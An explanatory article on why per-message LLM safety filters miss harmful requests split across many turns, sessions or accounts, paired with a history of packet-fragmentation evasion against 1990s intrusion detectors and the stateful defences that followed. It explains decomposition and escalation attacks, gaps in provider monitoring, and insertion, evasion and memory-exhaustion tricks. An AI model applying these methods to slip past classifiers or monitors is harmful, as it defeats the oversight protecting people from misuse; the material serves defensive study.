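# Stateless message filters versus harmful requests split across many conversation turns

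## Filters that read one message, and requests spread over many

A message filter is a program, usually a trained classifier, that reads text going into or out of a language model and can block it. Companies that offer models such as ChatGPT and Claude to the public use these filters to keep people from getting help with things like malware or biological weapons. The simplest filters judge each message alone. This works when a harmful request fits into one message, but works badly when someone spreads it over ten, because each message can be harmless by itself and the filter never examines them together. Network intrusion detectors, which scan computer traffic for attacks, had the same weakness in the 1990s, when attackers split attacks across packets. Defenders responded by making the detectors keep track of earlier packets.

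Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, write that most language model services judge only the current request when deciding whether to accept or refuse it. But the largest providers also use other checks, some of which cover earlier requests.

### Where the safeguards sit

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safety work behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and offline detection after the fact. Anthropic lists similar safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

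The first layer is the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. Since it normally reads the whole conversation, it may detect where the conversation is heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which harmful intent can be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. Developers don't rely on this layer alone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call it brittle and cite a long line of work that got harmful content out of safety-trained models.

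Filters are the second layer, and they run during the conversation. An input filter checks what the user wrote, and an output filter checks what the model is about to send back. For Astra, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier first checks every message for any connection to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it finds one, a slower model trained to reason about safety identifies the type of threat in the reply, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. The slower model therefore runs on only a small part of the traffic, which matters when filters have to process so much text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company's own classifiers handle trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a filter flags a message, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

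Providers also review accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove access to the most advanced capabilities, or ban the account. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, which reveals behavior that looks like a violation "only in aggregate". These reviews can cover months of activity, but by the time they happen, the user usually has the answers.

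### What the model reads and what the filter reads

The model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a guide for programmers, explains that the customer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. At the tenth turn, the model receives the nine earlier turns and the new message. OpenAI's customers can do the same, or they can let OpenAI store the earlier turns and refer to them by an identifier. Either way, OpenAI charges for all the earlier text again as input.

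If a program rereads a conversation from the start at every turn, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Suppose each turn adds 200 tokens. After ten turns the conversation is 2,000 tokens long, but the program has read 200 + 400 + … + 2,000 = 11,000 tokens. After a hundred turns the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, and the program has read just over a million. In general, *n* turns of *L* tokens require reading *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The model has to do this rereading to follow the conversation, but a filter can run on the latest message alone, which saves computation.

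Some software lets customers filter only part of a conversation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter called a guardrail, and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows how to mark the part that the guardrail should assess. In the example, a user asks for a playlist of two pop songs and then for two heavy metal songs. The model receives the whole exchange, but the guardrail assesses only the heavy metal request. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, offers the same choice as a single setting, which its *BedrockGuardrailConfig* recommends for better performance and lower costs in multi-turn conversations.

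A filter can also end up reading only the last message by accident. Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the open-source website software, describes two filters that received the full chat history but inspected only the final message. These documents show that the gap exists in real products, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because the Strands switch is off by default and AWS's guardrail assesses all the messages unless the customer marks some of them.

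Where the gap does exist, the model and the filter are judging different texts. If a user writes "and the second one?", the earlier turns make the question precise for the model, but a filter that receives only those four words has little to evaluate.

### State, and how far it reaches

A filter is *stateless* if it judges each item with no memory of earlier ones, and *stateful* if it keeps a record of earlier items and uses it to judge the next. Programmers also call interfaces like Anthropic's "stateless", meaning that the server keeps nothing between requests, so the customer has to send the history again each time. A filter behind such an interface can still judge the whole conversation, because the history arrives with the request.

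That makes **one conversation** the easiest scope for a memory to cover. The provider usually doesn't need to store or look up anything. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a newer stateful defense, says that early ones worked at this scope. So do the exchange classifiers that some providers now run, which judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it.

The next scope is **one account over many conversations**. A monitor that reads only the current conversation can't see what the user wrote in earlier ones. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) starts from the premise that a defender may never observe the complete sequence when the parts of a request are in separate sessions. To cover an account, the provider must keep some information from each conversation and link it to a user. OpenAI has a safeguard called safety context that combines safety signals from different conversations,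 and it has expanded what it monitors for users it considers high-risk.

The widest spread is across **many accounts**. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can judge their combined activity. Even a single account can be ambiguous, because a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user. Some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says that one of its monitors, which watches for the model exceeding its instructions, cannot join these requests into a complete sequence.

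Grouping related requests is harder than judging them. Sun and colleagues write that a monitor can stop the attack if it can group all the requests belonging to one attacker's task.

### Escalation and decomposition

People spread a harmful request over many messages in two ways, and the difference between them decides how much memory a defender needs.

In a guessing game, a chatbot holds a secret four-digit number, and a filter blocks any message that asks for the number and any reply that contains four digits in a row. One player chats about the rules, asks for a hint, asks for a better hint, and finally asks for the number. This is *multi-turn escalation*, which moves one conversation by small steps from harmless requests to a harmful one. The steps make the chatbot more likely to comply, but the last message is still a request for the number, so the filter has a chance to catch it. The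 filter can miss the request if its wording depends on earlier messages ("so what is it, then?"), but the reply still has to contain the number, so the filter can block it there.

Another player asks for the first digit, then the second, the third and the fourth, and writes down the answers. This player is using *decomposition*, which means splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless, in one conversation or several. The player puts the digits together on a notepad, which no filter reads, so no message has to ask for the whole number and no reply has to contain it.

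Pramod and colleagues, whose work is a benchmark for monitors, state the idea formally. Let *h* be the harmful goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ the sub-requests. Read the symbol ⊨ as "is enough to accomplish". The sub-requests are a decomposition of *h* when

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

The parts of a decomposition together accomplish the goal *h*, but none does so alone. In the game, *k* is four. The second condition defeats any stateless filter, however clever. If the filter's rule is to block whatever accomplishes *h* by itself, the rule doesn't block any of the parts.

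The definition doesn't say how to treat partial progress toward the goal. Before the first answer there are 10,000 possible numbers, and the four answers cut that to 1,000, then 100, then 10, then 1. Once three digits are known, anyone can find the number in at most ten guesses, even though the goal is technically still unmet. A defender has to decide how much progress to allow before stepping in.

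The operator of the game could tighten the stateless filter until it blocks every reply containing a digit. That would protect the number, but it would also block the player's score, the count of rounds left and the date. If the evidence that *TwinGate* cites from the CASE-Bench benchmark is right, real stateless defenses miss harmful intent spread over harmless-looking messages and also flag complicated but legitimate work that takes many steps. A stateful filter can do better by recording which digits are already out and refusing to release the third.

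The game makes the stateful filter look better than it would elsewhere, however, because the game has only one secret and everyone knows what it is. Pramod and colleagues point out that in practice nobody can list all the harmful goals in advance. A question about a chemical or a piece of code may be part of a seriously harmful plan or of many ordinary projects.

Escalation by definition stays within one conversation, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation sees all the evidence. The same monitor may see only part of a decomposed request, because a player can ask for two digits today and two next week in a new conversation, or get a friend to ask for half of them.

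### Measuring a monitor

A *monitor* is any system that watches an interaction and raises an alarm, with the message filter as the simplest case. Four measures describe how well one works. Take a monitor that checks 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
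| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. So even with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags about twelve harmless cases for every harmful one.

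The reason is that harmful conversations are rare. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same monitor flags 800 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of almost 99%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is. They cap the false-positive rate at 10% and report the recall a monitor achieves within that limit.

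Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. *AUC* evaluates the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation, the harmful one scores higher in all but one (4 against 6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

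The provider still has to pick a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the monitor catches two of the three harmful conversations with no false alarms. Lowering it to 4 catches all three but also flags one harmless conversation. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flag more broadly than those for its earlier models. It calls the extra coverage a "safety margin" and accepts that it will block some harmless requests.

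Memory can improve the scores themselves, because a monitor that has the earlier messages can distinguish cases that look identical one message at a time. But rereading those messages takes more computation, and a longer history contains more innocent material that could set off a false alarm. Monitoring beyond a single conversation also depends on records that OpenAI, for example, has promised some customers not to keep.

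## How split packets defeated early intrusion detectors

By the late 1990s, companies could choose among several network intrusion detectors, which scan computer traffic for attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four of the most popular in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* and found ways to hide an attack from every one. Most of their methods relied on how networks split data into pieces and how the receiving machine reassembles them.

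### How networks cut data up

Networks carry data in packets. A packet is a block of data preceded by a header, which holds the sender's and receiver's addresses. A packet may cross several networks, joined by machines called routers, and each network has its own limit on packet size. When a packet is too big for the next network, the Internet Protocol (IP) allows the router to cut it into smaller packets called fragments. O'Reilly's *IP Fragmentation and Reassembly*, a textbook chapter, explains that routers farther along may cut the fragments again. The receiving machine then has to rebuild the original packet, a process called *reassembly*.

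The RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981), the standard that defines IP, gives the example of a packet with 452 bytes of data and a 20-byte header that must cross a network with a limit of 280 bytes per packet. That leaves room for 260 bytes of data, but IP only allows cuts at multiples of 8 bytes, so the first fragment carries 256 and the second carries the remaining 196. Both fragments have the same identification number, so the receiver can tell that they belong together. Each also has an offset, which gives its place in the original packet in units of 8 bytes. The offset is 0 for the first fragment and 32 for the second, because 32 × 8 = 256. A flag on the first fragment means that more follow.

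The receiver stores the fragments until it has them all and then passes on the whole packet. The offsets let it do this even when the fragments arrive out of order. If a fragment never arrives, a timer runs out and the receiver discards the others. The standard recommended starting the timer at 15 seconds.

Data also gets cut up before it reaches any router. Programs such as web browsers mostly use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which gives them a reliable, ordered stream of bytes, according to Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*. TCP software cuts the stream into segments and sends each segment in an IP packet. It numbers the bytes, and the receiver uses these *sequence numbers* to sort the segments and notice missing ones. If TCP divides a web request into segments, a router can then break one of those packets into fragments. To read the request, a detector has to rebuild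 the packets from the fragments first, and then the stream from the segments.

### Matching patterns, one packet at a time

The detectors of the 1990s were mostly passive, meaning they received copies of the packets on the network and had no part in delivering the originals. Most used *signature analysis*, comparing the traffic with patterns from known attacks. A pattern was often just a short string of characters. For example, one attack on web servers used a script named "phf", so a detector could search web requests for those three letters.

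Suppose a detector searches each packet separately for the word "candy". It will find the word if the whole word is in one packet. But if one packet ends in "can" and the next begins with "dy", neither contains the word and the detector misses it. The receiver then joins the two pieces and gets "candy". The sender doesn't have to split the word deliberately, because a router can split packets during normal operation.

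If the vendor added "can" to the list of patterns, the detector would raise an alarm on almost any page of English. Giving the detector a memory works better. If the pieces arrive in order, it only has to keep the last four characters of each connection and search them together with the next packet. If "dy" arrives before "can", however, this method produces "dycan", so the detector has to store the pieces and sort them by number, as the receiver does, to find the word. Cisco Press, which publishes networking textbooks, separates stateless signatures, which it calls "atomic", from those that need memory.

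Packet filters, which routers use to block unwanted traffic, had already faced a version of the problem. *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering* (Ziemba, Reed and Traina, 1995) explained that these filters generally checked only the first fragment of a packet, because it contained the header information they needed. They let the other fragments through, since the receiver can't rebuild a packet without its first fragment. Attackers could get past the filters by making the first fragment look harmless and putting the forbidden header information in a later one.

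Ziemba and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no memory. The router discards any later fragment that starts early enough to reach the header fields the filter checks, and ordinary traffic almost never contains such a fragment. This works because those fields are at known positions. An intrusion detector searches for a word that could be anywhere in the data, so it has no fixed position to protect.

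### What a passive monitor can't know

A detector needs to reassemble the traffic as the receiver does. Ptacek and Newsham argued that a passive detector often can't, because the packets don't contain enough information to predict what the receiving machine will do with them. The detector works from a copy of the traffic, usually on a different machine and often in a different part of the network.

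The prediction can fail for ordinary reasons. The receiver may have run out of memory and dropped the packet. The packet may have a wrong checksum, a number computed from its contents and used to detect errors. Most systems discard such a packet, but some older ones might accept it. Each packet also has a limit on how many routers it may pass through, so it can reach the detector but expire before it gets to the receiver. In each case, the detector has an exact copy of the packet but can't determine whether the receiver will process it.

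Ptacek and Newsham call a problem *ambiguous* if the detector can't reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine such problems. The detector would need a map of the network to resolve two of them, and would need to know the receiver's configuration to resolve a third. The other six depend on the receiver's operating system.

An attacker can turn a wrong prediction into a hiding place in two ways:

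- **Insertion:** the detector accepts a packet that the receiver rejects. Say the sender transmits "candy" one letter at a time and slips in an extra "x" that the receiver will throw away. The detector keeps the "x" and reads "canxdy", which doesn't match the pattern, while the receiver reads "candy".
- **Evasion:** the detector rejects a packet that the receiver accepts. If the detector wrongly discards the packet with the "c", it reads "andy", and the receiver again reads "candy".

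Insertion works when the detector accepts packets that the receiver rejects. Making the detector stricter can prevent this, but each extra check can also make it reject packets that the receiver accepts, which allows evasion. The detector is safe from both attacks only if it accepts exactly the same packets as the receiver, but it usually watches many receivers that run different software. Ptacek and Newsham found more ways to carry out insertion in the products they tested, but they considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging because it can make the detector miss an entire connection.

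### When the same fragments make two different words

Even if the detector and the receiver accept the same packets, they can put them together differently. This *reassembly ambiguity* comes from fragments that overlap. Each fragment's offset gives its place in the original packet, but a sender can transmit two fragments that cover the same place with different data.

Suppose a packet has room for five letters, each standing for an 8-byte block of data. The fragment "DDY" arrives first, for positions 3 to 5, followed by "CAN" for positions 1 to 3. The fragments overlap at position 3, where the first has a D and the second has an N. The packet becomes CADDY if the receiver keeps the earlier letter, or CANDY if it keeps the later one.

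The sample procedure in the 1981 standard keeps the copy that arrived more recently. However, Ziemba and colleagues pointed out that no standard required a safe way of handling overlaps, and the makers of operating systems made different choices. Ptacek and Newsham recorded how several systems treated overlaps, both in IP fragments and in TCP segments. Under the rules they report, the example would come out like this:

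| Operating system | Pieces are IP fragments | Pieces are TCP segments |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | CADDY | CADDY |
| Solaris 2.6 | CADDY | CANDY |
| Linux | CANDY | CANDY |
| HP-UX 9.01 | CANDY | CANDY |
| Irix 5.3 | CANDY | CANDY |

Solaris followed one rule for fragments and the other for segments, so knowing the operating system isn't enough without knowing how it behaves at each level.

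A detector that follows the Windows rule reads CADDY in traffic to a Linux machine, while the Linux machine reads CANDY. If the detector switches to the Linux rule, the sender can target a Windows machine by sending "NDY" before "CAD". The Windows machine then reads CANDY, and the detector reads CADDY. The detector could rebuild everything once under each rule and search all the versions, but this would take several times the work. It could still miss what a receiver reads if the receiver's reassembly software has bugs. Ptacek and Newsham thought such bugs quite likely because the software is so complicated. In one version of Unix, the code that handles incoming TCP data ran to more than 2,000 lines.

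A detector could wait for the receiver's TCP acknowledgment before trusting a piece of data, but this is of limited help because the acknowledgment gives only the number of the next byte the receiver expects. If the sender has transmitted two versions of the same bytes, the acknowledgment is the same whichever version the receiver kept.

Overlaps are suspicious in themselves. Ptacek and Newsham acknowledge that they are uncommon in normal traffic, and that a connection made up entirely of overlapping segments is almost certainly an attack. A detector can raise an alarm about the overlap without working out what the data contains. They thought this was better than nothing but a poor basis for a design, because the administrator would learn that someone was attacking a machine but not what the attack was. The standard for IPv6, a newer version of the Internet Protocol, later required receivers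 to abandon any packet with overlapping fragments, with an optional exception for exact duplicates, according to a FreeBSD code change that quotes the standard. The rule doesn't cover packets that follow the 1981 standard.

### Deciding when to forget

A detector that follows TCP connections needs a record for each one, with the addresses at both ends and the current sequence numbers. It has to decide when to open and delete each record, and it can get either decision wrong.

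If the detector opens a record only after seeing the handshake that starts a connection, it misses every connection whose handshake it didn't see. If it opens a record for any data that arrives, an attacker can send fake data in advance and leave the detector with the wrong sequence numbers for the real connection.

Deciding when to delete records is also difficult. A TCP connection can stay open indefinitely without sending anything, so the detector eventually has to delete its records of idle connections. A sender can transmit the first half of the word, wait for the record to be deleted, and then send the second half. Ptacek and Newsham call this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way. Keeping records longer takes more memory and can also cause errors. Two machines can close a connection and open a new one with the same addresses,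 and a detector that still holds the old record will check the new packets against the wrong sequence numbers.

### What happens when the detector can't keep up

The paper's second main argument is about what happens when a detector crashes or falls behind. A firewall stands between a network and the outside and controls the traffic coming in. If a good firewall crashes, nothing gets through, so the network stays protected. Engineers say that such a system *fails closed*. A passive detector only receives copies of the traffic, so when it stops working, the originals keep flowing unmonitored. It *fails open* because it is passive, however good its software is.

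That gives an attacker a reason to overload the detector first. The detector is easier to overload than the machines it protects, because each machine handles only its own traffic, while the detector has to read every machine's packets and imitate how each one processes them. The attacker can try to use up the detector's processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity.

Unfinished fragments can fill a detector's memory. The 1981 standard estimates the space a receiver needs for reassembly by multiplying the data rate by the time it waits for missing pieces. In its example, 10 kilobits per second for 15 seconds comes to 150 kilobits. Ptacek and Newsham ran their tests on a 10-megabit-per-second network. If someone filled that network with fragments of incomplete packets, a detector that waited 15 seconds would have to hold 150 megabits, or about 19 megabytes, a large part of the memory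 in an ordinary PC of the time. The detector could discard old fragments sooner, but it might then lose pieces of a real attack.

Besides raising an alarm, some of the products, such as NetRanger, could make a router block the address an attack seemed to come from. This doesn't stop the detector from failing open, since a crashed detector can't trigger a block. And because the sender of a packet can forge its return address, an attacker could stage a fake attack that appeared to come from an important server, and the detector would cut that server off. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to let their detectors respond automatically to attacks that are easy to forge.

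### What the tests found

The four products were RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and a test version of NFR from Network Flight Recorder. NFR was a programmable monitoring engine that customers could build a detector on, and the other three were finished detectors.

In each test, Ptacek and Newsham sent packets toward a target computer running FreeBSD 2.2 and watched whether the intrusion detector reported an attack. The packets nearly always carried the same web request, containing the string "phf", which all four products recognized. The tests varied how the packets carried that request. In almost every test, a program on the target printed the data it received, so the testers could compare it with what the detector reported. In some tests the target was supposed to reject the packets, so the correct result was no alarm. When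 a product failed to report an attack, they restarted it, repeated the test several times, and checked that it still recognized the plain request.

There were 27 tests in all. These seven show the main results:

| How the string traveled | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one segment | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| In one-character segments, in order | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
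| The same, with one segment out of order | Alarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| The same, in random order | Alarm | Missed | Not tested | Missed | Missed |
| In IP fragments, in order | Alarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| In segments with a wrong TCP checksum | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| In the packet that opens the connection | Alarm | Alarm | Missed | Missed | Alarm |

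All four products caught the string when it arrived one character at a time, so they were keeping some record of earlier packets. This worked as long as the segments came in order, but a single segment out of order was enough to evade three of the products. IP fragments evaded all four, even when they arrived in order.

NFR's failure with fragments is the most instructive. Ptacek and Newsham confirmed in a separate check that NFR could reassemble a fragmented packet, but it couldn't find a pattern in a TCP stream whose packets had arrived in fragments. The product had the memory it needed, but its pattern search didn't benefit from it.

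The last two rows show the trade-off between insertion and evasion in real products. RealSecure and NFR were lenient. They accepted segments with a wrong checksum, which a receiver would reject, but they also read the data in the opening packet, which the TCP standard requires receivers to accept. SessionWall-3 was strict and ignored both. NetRanger made both errors, accepting the segments with a wrong checksum and ignoring the data in the opening packet.

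The results are much more useful for showing that the detectors had holes than for ranking them. Ptacek and Newsham warn against counting failures, because a single missing feature, such as handling fragments, could make a product fail a whole group of tests. They also had to test NetRanger over the internet at an organization that already owned one, and skipped seven of the tests there.

The paper's evidence on overlaps is weaker than its evidence on fragments. The test with overlapping IP fragments couldn't show which overlap rule a product followed, because none of the products could find the string even in fragments that didn't overlap. According to the paper's text, SessionWall-3 and NFR reassembled overlapping TCP segments wrongly, but in its results table both products raised the alarm. The main evidence that reassembly is ambiguous is therefore the differences between operating systems,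 which are sufficient. None of the 27 tests overloaded a detector, so the argument about failing open is based on the design of passive detectors, not on these experiments.

Many of the holes were easy to close, for example by verifying checksums and sorting segments by sequence number. Ptacek and Newsham took the more basic failures as a sign that vendors had hardly tested their products, since segments arrive out of order in normal traffic too. The ambiguities were harder to fix, because a detector could not tell from the packets alone which version of overlapping data the receiver had kept. Defenders later rewrote the traffic so that it could be read only one way, or told the detector which operating system each machine ran.

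## How network defenders added state, and what it cost

When Ptacek and Newsham tested their four detectors in 1998, firewalls had been keeping records of earlier packets for a few years. Detectors needed to remember more than firewalls, because they had to know what a connection carried as well as who had opened it. Over the next decade, researchers tried rebuilding the traffic, rewriting it, and studying the machines that received it. All of this took memory, which attackers could now try to fill.

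### The connection table

A company usually wants its staff to reach outside websites without letting outsiders connect to its own machines. The websites' replies have to get in, but a stateless packet filter can identify replies only by their headers. The sender writes the header, so an outsider can make a packet look like a reply even if nobody inside sent a request.

*Stateful inspection*, which firewalls offered from the mid-1990s, replaces this guess with a lookup. When a machine inside the network opens a connection, the firewall records the address and port number at each end in a table. (A port number identifies a program on a machine.) A packet from outside gets in only if it matches an entry in the table.

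In *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005) designed a similar table for a device that traffic passes through. The device uses a packet's addresses and ports to calculate where in memory the connection's record should be. If the record exists, the device updates it. Otherwise, it creates one if the packet is a request to open a connection and drops the packet if not. Each record takes 32 bytes, enough for the addresses and ports, the next sequence number due from each side, and a few details about missing data.

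The table shows which connection a packet belongs to, but not what the connection carries. If the reply to an inside machine has "can" in one packet and "dy" in the next, both packets match the row and the firewall lets both in.

### Bro, which rebuilt the stream first

Bro, an intrusion detector by Vern Paxson of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was in production use from early 1996, according to *Experiences Learned from Bro*. Paxson's paper *Bro* describes a system with two parts. An "event engine" turns packets into a series of events, such as a new connection or a request for a web page, and a "policy script interpreter" applies the site's own rules to those events. The rules deal with whole requests, so their writers don't have to consider how a sender might split one up. Paxson (1997) adds that this division made Bro easy to extend. Supporting another protocol generally meant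 adding an analyzer to the engine and writing rules for its events, with little effect on the rest of the system.

To rebuild a stream, Bro kept data until the receiver acknowledged it, so that it could detect whether the sender transmitted the same bytes again with different contents. It also stored any data that arrived ahead of a missing packet. Dharmapurikar and Paxson report that Bro set no limit on this out-of-order data and failed when memory ran out. Because Bro was passive, traffic kept flowing uninspected after it failed.

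Because Bro was passive, it also couldn't tell which of two overlapping pieces a receiver had kept. A detector can deal with this by following every possibility, which *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) calls "bifurcating analysis". This works when there are few possibilities. For example, in Telnet, an old remote login program, either the backspace or the delete key erases a letter, so the detector needs only two versions of what the user typed.

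But suppose a sender transmits two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: N or R, then I or O, then C or O, then E or T. The receiver might end up with NICE, ROOT or any of 14 other combinations. With two versions of each letter in a 20-letter message, the detector would have to track 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million.

### Rewriting the traffic

Handley and colleagues proposed removing the ambiguity before traffic reaches the detector. Their *normalizer* sits in the path of a site's incoming traffic and rewrites packets so that they can be read only one way. In the four-letter example, it could keep the first version of each letter to arrive and overwrite the second, so that the detector and the receiver would both read NOCT. The normalizer also reassembles fragments and sends on the complete packet, so receivers don't apply their own overlap rules.

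To find the ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and considered how an attacker could exploit each one. They listed 73 changes a normalizer could make, and their program, norm, made 54 of them. Some changes need no memory, such as clearing a bit in the IP header that must always be zero. Others require the normalizer to store fragments or data that the receiver hasn't yet acknowledged.

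Some of the normalizer's changes break useful features. For example, it can raise the limit on how many routers a packet can pass through, so that the packet doesn't expire between the detector and the receiver. But this stops traceroute from working, because that program sends packets with low limits to show network engineers which routers they pass. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site and warned that people tend to undervalue the features they give up.

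The norm program was fast enough for the networks of its time. On a PC that cost less than $1,000, it processed a recording of ordinary traffic at about 101,000 packets per second, or 397 megabits per second. The recording held 100,000 packets, and norm made over 112,000 changes to them, nearly all routine adjustments to IP headers. In a harsher test, Handley and colleagues cut the packets into about three million fragments and shuffled them. Norm ran slower the more they shuffled the fragments, down to 41 megabits per second. These tests measured only the work done in memory, not receiving and sending packets.

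Restarting the normalizer was harder to handle. Any monitor has to restart occasionally, and when it does, it loses its records of connections that are still open. An attacker can keep a connection open and wait for a restart. If the normalizer then dropped every packet from a connection it had no record of, it would cut off all the legitimate users, but creating a new record for each of these packets would let anyone fill its memory with fake ones.

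Handley and colleagues used the receiver's memory instead. When a packet arrives from outside for a connection the normalizer has no record of, the normalizer removes the data and forwards the rest as a keep-alive, a message that checks whether a connection is still open. The receiver acknowledges it only if the connection exists, and the normalizer creates a record when it sees that acknowledgment. TCP makes the sender retransmit the removed data, so nothing is lost.

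The normalizer can't recover the window scaling setting this way after a restart. The two machines exchange it only at the start of a connection, and the normalizer needs it to determine whether the receiver will accept a packet. The normalizer can save the setting in storage that survives a restart. It can instead prevent all connections from using window scaling, but this slows fast connections over long distances.

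Normalization can't remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent, and some programs take that byte out of the stream. If a sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b", one program receives "robot" and another receives "root". Both readings are legitimate, and the normalizer has no information about which program is running. Handley and colleagues thought this case probably mattered little in practice, because the programs that they knew of kept to one reading for a whole connection, and a detector could track both readings.

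### Learning how each receiver behaves

The alternative is to leave the traffic alone and give the detector a record of how each machine on the network treats ambiguous traffic. *Active mapping*, a technique from 2003, builds this record by sending test packets to each machine and examining the results, as Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Evasion Techniques*. When overlapping fragments arrive later, the detector looks up the receiving machine and applies the rule that machine uses.

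This avoids the side effects of rewriting, but the profiles can be wrong. Firewalls may block the test packets, and busy routers may drop them. Many networks also reassign addresses or let several machines share one, so an address's profile may describe the wrong machine. A less intrusive method infers each machine's operating system from its ordinary traffic, but it fails if the machine never sends the right kind of packet.

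Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source detectors, use a simpler method, often called *target-based reassembly*, in which the administrator assigns a reassembly rule to each protected address (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025, *Overlapping data in network protocols*). Someone then has to keep the assignments up to date, possibly for hundreds of machines or more, and the detector's developers have to notice when a new version of an operating system behaves differently. The rules in both products came from studies that Judy Novak and Steve Sturges published in 2005 and 2007.

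### Memory for a million connections

In 2006, many vendors advertised detectors that could follow a million connections at once. Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, put the minimum record at 128 bits, or 16 bytes. They thought typical products probably kept at least ten times as much, because full normalization requires storing recent data as well. Dharmapurikar and Paxson also considered how much out-of-order data to store, and thought 25 kilobytes per connection a reasonable limit. For a million connections, the totals are:

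| What the detector keeps | Per connection | For a million connections |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum record | 16 bytes | 16 MB |
| Dharmapurikar and Paxson's record | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| A record with data for normalization | 160 bytes | 160 MB |
| The full allowance of out-of-order data | 25 KB | 25 GB |

The last row is a worst case that ordinary traffic doesn't come near. Dharmapurikar and Paxson studied recordings from five sites, the largest a university network with about 50,000 machines. Gaps in the data were common, and at some sites 10% to 20% of connections had at least one. But most gaps closed in less than a hundredth of a second, when the late packet arrived. No site ever had as much as 600 kilobytes of out-of-order data waiting at once. None of these sites had a million connections open at the same time, but even ten times as much waiting data would be only 6 megabytes.

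Timeouts add to the memory a detector needs. The recording from the 50,000-machine network has 5.62 million connections in 6,167 seconds, or about 900 new ones per second. If a detector keeps each record for two minutes after the last packet, it holds about 110,000 records of connections that have gone quiet. If it waits an hour, it holds about 3.3 million, which take up over 100 megabytes at 32 bytes each. Shorter timeouts save memory but make the "Sneakers" attack easier.

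A 512-megabyte memory module, available in 2005, could hold about 16 million of the 32-byte records, so the amount of memory was manageable, but its speed and packaging were a problem. Varghese and colleagues wanted to run a detector at 20 gigabits per second on each of a network switch's line cards, the boards that hold its connections. A table for a million connections was too big for the detector chip, so each card would have needed several chips and external memory.

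### Attackers who fill the memory

An attacker can exploit the difference between 600 kilobytes and 25 gigabytes by deliberately leaving gaps in many connections and never filling them. The device eventually runs out of memory and has to discard something.

A device may forward an out-of-order packet to the receiver and keep a copy to inspect later. If it discards the copy before the sender fills the gap, the receiver gets the complete message without any inspection. The device can prevent this by ending the connection, but then a flood of gaps would also disconnect innocent users.

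Dharmapurikar and Paxson propose holding the first two out-of-order packets instead of forwarding them. If the device has to discard them, the sender transmits them again because the receiver hasn't seen them, so the connection is delayed instead of lost. When a third out-of-order packet arrives, the device forwards all three, because a TCP sender relies on three duplicate acknowledgments from the receiver to detect a missing packet quickly. In the recordings, at least 85% of gaps involved fewer than three waiting packets, so this protects most legitimate connections.

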